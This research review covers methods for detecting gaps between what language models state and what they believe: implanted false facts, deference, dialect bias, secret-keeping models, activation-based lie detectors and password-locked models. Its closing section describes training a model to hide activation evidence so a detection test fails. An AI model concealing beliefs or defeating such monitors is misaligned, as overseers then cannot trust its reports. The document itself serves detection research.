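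Researchers tested how deeply a model held an implanted false belief by checking whether it used the false fact in related tasks, kept to it under challenge, and represented it internally like a true one. In one related task, a model trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450 °F had to write code for a smart oven. Most of the implanted facts passed the first two tests. Telling the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles only slightly reduced how often they gave the false answer. Longer reasoning made almost no difference.

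Models that had only been told to pretend a false claim was true gave the false answer to ordinary questions. Unlike models trained to believe the claim, they often dropped it when told to examine their own reasoning. Telling a model to do this can therefore sometimes distinguish pretence from a belief that training has changed.

The absurd facts were less stable. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Asking this model only one kind of question would be a misleading test of what it believes.

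Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to separate implanted false facts from true ones, using a smaller model. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers note that a detectable difference need not mean the model disbelieves the facts, because the generated documents also differ from ordinary text in style.

The researchers could often get the models to mention the implanted fact simply by asking whether they had any surprising beliefs. The models had probably learned to associate the fact with words such as "surprising" and "unexpected", which appeared much more often in the generated documents than in ordinary web pages, so their answers may not have reflected any surprise of their own. In another test, models mentioned the implanted fact about as often when asked for true information they had recently been trained on as when asked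 for false information. They seem to have been reporting what was prominent in their training rather than what they doubted.

Tests on such models may therefore be too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each trained for one narrow purpose. Researchers could read that purpose from changes in the models' activations, even on unrelated text, and the traces were much stronger than those left by ordinary post-training. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens these traces, which is one reason Slocum and colleagues added the web pages.

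Slocum and colleagues' models could serve as comparison models in a surprise test, or as test cases for checking whether such a test works. The researchers did not measure surprisal in stories like the one about Anna.

### Weak answers and deference

The best evidence that models can fail to express what they know in an answer comes from the grammar tests, where having to answer a question hid what small models had learned. Slocum and colleagues found something similar when they tried to predict which false facts would be easy to implant. They asked the original model to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10, and separately measured the probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. The probabilities accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation in most of their later tests, while the ratings were much weaker predictors. Both methods involve questioning the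 model, so the difference must come from the form of the question and answer.

Deference is harder to study, because a user's claim can change a model's expectations as well as its answers. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tried to follow this process inside two models. They chose factual questions that the models normally answered correctly and added false claims such as "According to the BBC, the capital of France is New York". The models reasoned in writing before answering.

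At each point in the reasoning, the researchers copied the model's activations into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present in the activations. A candidate's *belief dominance* is the share of these trials in which its name appears. Subtracting the false answer's dominance from the true answer's gives a balance that is positive when the true answer dominates. The table gives the median balance for different additions to the question:

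| Addition to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer, mentioned neutrally | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, asserted as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, credited to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The same, with an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
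| The same, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A false assertion put the false answer ahead of the true one in Gemma but not in Llama. Mentioning the false answer without asserting it had a much smaller effect, so the extra word alone doesn't explain the shift.

The balance mostly agreed with the final answer. When a model gave the false answer, that answer usually dominated its activations too. The user's claim may have changed the model's belief, but the measure could also be picking up the answer the model is preparing to write. An instruction to trust the user gives no information about France's capital, yet Gemma's balance was much lower with that instruction than with one to trust its own knowledge. Belief dominance therefore can't distinguish a persuaded model from one that is only going along with the user.

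The researchers also amplified the losing candidate in the activations. This moved the relative scores of the two answers in the intended direction in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They counted any movement in that direction as a success, even if it was too small to change the answer.

Surprisal could help separate persuasion from deference. After the user's claim about New York, the researcher could add an encyclopedia entry about the French government and measure the surprisal of "Paris" there. If the surprisal stayed low while the model answered "New York", that would suggest deference. If it rose sharply, the claim would have changed the model's expectations beyond its reply to the user.

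### Prejudice and approved answers

Developers train chatbots not to insult ethnic groups, so prejudice is an obvious place to look for answers that reflect this training. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a method from the 1960s in which people heard the same passage in two accents and judged the speakers. They gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives that might describe the writer. The models included GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*.

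The models' explicit statements about Black people were favourable, but the models associated African American English with more negative adjectives. Gupta, in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*, gives "brilliant" and "intelligent" as examples of the explicit descriptions, and "aggressive" and "ignorant" as examples of those prompted by dialect.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), in its review of the study, notes that the gap was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained on human feedback. This would be expected if training had taught the models to give approved answers without removing the associations. However, one measurement named a race, while the other showed a way of writing, which can also suggest informality or social class. A model could therefore give different results for the two without contradicting itself.

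*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a like-for-like comparison, because some of its prompts name the dialect. Models also rated matching tweets either separately or together, and they showed more bias when they rated them together. Models' explicit statements are not always favourable, either. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), every model had unfavourable associations with African Americans even when the prompt named the group.

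*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) is the most detailed follow-up. Abdullah and Orji tested ten open-weight models on 260 sentences, each in four versions: Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models had to describe what the writer would be like as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with Standard American English, negative adjectives were on average about 17 per cent more probable for African American English, 13 per cent more probable for Nigerian Pidgin and about 15 per cent less probable for Nigerian Standard English.

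These effects are small, and the controls make them harder to interpret. Replacing the dialect sentence with "the person who likes red" or "the person who likes blue" also changed the adjectives' probabilities, and the dialect effects were only modestly larger. Some pairs of opposites both became more probable. For a roommate who wrote in Nigerian Pidgin, the probability of "loud" rose by about 42 per cent and that of "quiet" by about 39 per cent. People don't stereotype anyone as both, so the unfamiliar text may simply have shifted the probabilities of many words.

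Abdullah and Orji report that the dialects with the highest perplexity also had the most negative associations, with a correlation of 0.92. But there are only four dialects, and the value for Standard American English is zero by definition, so the correlation could easily be chance. They rely more on the pattern of particular words. For example, "foreign" was more than twice as probable for a neighbour who wrote in Nigerian Pidgin, which is hard to attribute to a general shift. They did not compare these probabilities with the models' explicit statements, so the study is evidence of dialect associations, but not of a gap between those associations and what these ten models say.

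### Models that conceal

Researchers who study concealment need models whose secrets they know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model. One gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another followed coded instructions without revealing what they meant. The third gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. Before trying to extract the secrets, the researchers checked that the models used them. For example, they asked the third kind questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender.

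They then gave another language model, the auditor, evidence from each secret-keeping model and asked it to guess the secret. Many of their methods improved the auditor's guesses. The most effective was prefilling the secret-keeping model's reply with words such as "My secret is:". Having that model write the user's side of the conversation also worked well, perhaps because it had been trained to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. Reading its activations also helped, but less.

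Using the words "My secret is:" is still a way of asking for the secret. To test the model that denies knowing the user's gender without asking it, a researcher could follow an ordinary conversation with a sentence in which the user picks up a coat, then compare the surprisal of "her coat" and "his coat". Running the same comparison on the model before the training that gave it the secret would show how much of any preference was already there.

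No published study seems to have run this kind of direct surprise test on a model that conceals its beliefs. Katz suggests that surprisal could help researchers understand a model's implicit knowledge, but tested it on topics such as causal statements and metaphors, where the models had no reason to conceal anything.

The closest relative is a test of recognition. In a Concealed Information Test, the police show a suspect several possible murder weapons, including the real one, and measure bodily responses. A suspect who has never heard the details should respond similarly to all of them, but the culprit may respond more strongly to the real weapon. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, applied the idea to activations. The model receives a multiple-choice question, and the researcher records its activations at the last token of each option. On questions that the model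 answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal, the researcher calculates

w = average of (activations at the correct option − mean activations at the wrong options)

For a new question, the option whose activations point most strongly in the direction w counts as the one the model recognises. When eight models were told to give wrong answers, this method found the right answer to 70 to 87 per cent of the questions they could otherwise answer. On questions the models couldn't answer, it was right 28 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It was also 93 per cent accurate on a *password-locked* model, which other researchers had trained to answer correctly only when given a password.

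The network seems to use this information. When Dingeto added the direction w to the activations at a wrong option, one model chose that option 19 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions.

The method could also distinguish a model that hides knowledge from one that lacks it. After training that removed a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, its recognition of the right answers fell from 85 per cent to 39 per cent, close to the 35 per cent for questions it had never been able to answer. However, a low score can't show whether the model lost the knowledge or never had it.

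A high score with a wrong answer isn't proof of concealment either. Dingeto also tested a model with no reason to conceal, using trivia questions that it had sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Using the activations to pick an answer gave the right one 71 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for choosing the answer the model wrote most often. The model had useful information that did not reliably reach its answers.

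### When asking is enough

Smolin and Wilder give the best evidence that capable models' answers can be trusted as reports of what the models believe. They inferred a single degree of belief from a model's 16 responses to each case, then checked how much of this they could have learned by asking the model once for a probability, such as the probability that a patient has kidney disease.

They compared two ways of predicting each of the other 15 responses. One used only the stated probability, and the other used every response except the one to be predicted. Accuracy was the share of pairs of cases that the prediction put in the right order, so guessing would give 0.5. They then calculated

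share recovered = (accuracy from the stated probability − 0.5) / (accuracy from all other responses − 0.5)

If all the other responses gave an accuracy of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93 per cent. The share was over 90 per cent in the best of the nine models tested and lower in the weaker ones. A share of 90 per cent means that asking 15 more questions would have added little to the predictions, not that 90 per cent of the stated probabilities were correct.

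None of these experiments tested a model with a reason to conceal its beliefs. A model gains nothing by misreporting a patient's risk of kidney disease or the likely result of a survey. Werewolf is a game of deception, but the researchers always put the model in the position of a non-werewolf trying to find a werewolf.

Consistency would not reveal a model that lies carefully. If a model reported a false probability and made every decision as though it were true, the method would wrongly infer that the model believed it, and would predict the model's other responses very well. The researcher needs some evidence that is unaffected by the model's reason to conceal its beliefs.

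The game Werewolf could test whether surprisal reveals a belief that a model is hiding. A werewolf knows who the other werewolves are and has good reason to defend them. When the players vote someone out, the transcript shows that player's role. A researcher could have a model play a werewolf, ask it whether its partner Jamie is innocent, and then measure the surprisal of "Werewolf" when Jamie's role is revealed. The researcher would compare this with a second run in which the model doesn't have the private information. This would be an easy test, because the secret is in the text the model has just processed, but a method that failed it would be unlikely to find a secret learned in training.

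### False alarms

When Abdullah and Orji swapped one favourite colour for another, the probabilities of unrelated adjectives changed. A researcher who tests enough propositions will therefore find some gaps that don't reflect a difference between what the model states and what it believes. To decide how large a gap must be to take seriously, the researcher can run the same procedure on many propositions that the model has no reason to misreport and see how often gaps of each size appear.

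Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if the model rarely conceals its beliefs. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 propositions and the model conceals its belief about 100 of them. If the test flags 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it produces 80 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about 86 per cent of the flags are wrong. The test would still help the researcher choose which propositions to investigate, but a flag alone would not justify accusing the model of lying.

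Combining independent signals can help. Dingeto compared activations with clues from the outputs alone, such as the model's confidence in its answer. For the password-locked model, a random concealed answer scored higher than a random answer the model didn't know 89 per cent of the time using activations, 85 per cent using outputs, and 93 per cent using both. The outputs did well because this model gave its false answers with low confidence, and they were less useful when a model gave false answers confidently. Nobody has checked whether adding surprisal in unrelated stories would improve the results.

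### Access to probabilities

Outside researchers can rarely run the full procedure on a leading closed model because companies provide few or no token probabilities. According to Cywiński and colleagues, as of 2025 external auditors were generally given access only to a model's inputs and outputs, even when they tested it before release.

If an interface lets a researcher supply the start of a text for the model to continue, repeated sampling can estimate some of the missing probabilities. A word with a surprisal of 4 bits should appear in about one continuation in 16, so a few hundred samples give a reasonable estimate. But a word with a surprisal of 13 bits appears only about once in 8,000. Sampling is therefore practical for comparing two likely endings, but measuring how surprising a rare violation is takes many more samples.

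Closed models also rarely have a public version to compare against, because the model from before post-training, or before a suspicious change, usually stays inside the company. Developers have both versions and all the probabilities, so they could run these tests now. Evaluators could too, if developers gave them the same access.

### Training that hides the signal

Training could also make a gap disappear without making the model honest. Dingeto trained a model to answer correctly after a trigger and wrongly without it, and trained its activations to show no sign that it recognised the right answer. The recognition test then did no better than on questions a model can't answer, although the model still answered well when given the trigger. Dingeto had earlier reported that one version of the test still worked after this training, but withdrew the claim after finding that the test had been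 scored on questions used to build it.

Nobody seems to have tried the equivalent attack on surprisal, but part of it would be easy. Training a model on stories in which cakes come out perfectly at 450 °F should remove its surprise at such stories. Developers could do this by accident if they used a surprise test to find gaps and then trained the model until the test showed none. Keeping some test stories out of training would help detect this.

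Hiding a belief from every possible story is harder, because the model still needs the information for any task that depends on it. The documents Slocum and colleagues used changed the models' answers, advice and oven code together. If training changes a model's expectations everywhere and the model stops using the old fact, it has lost the belief rather than hidden it. A model that uses the old fact only under rare conditions, as a password-locked model does, is more difficult to test. A surprise test would probably find the fact if training had changed only the model's answers. If training had also changed its expectations in ordinary stories, the researcher might have to find the password first.
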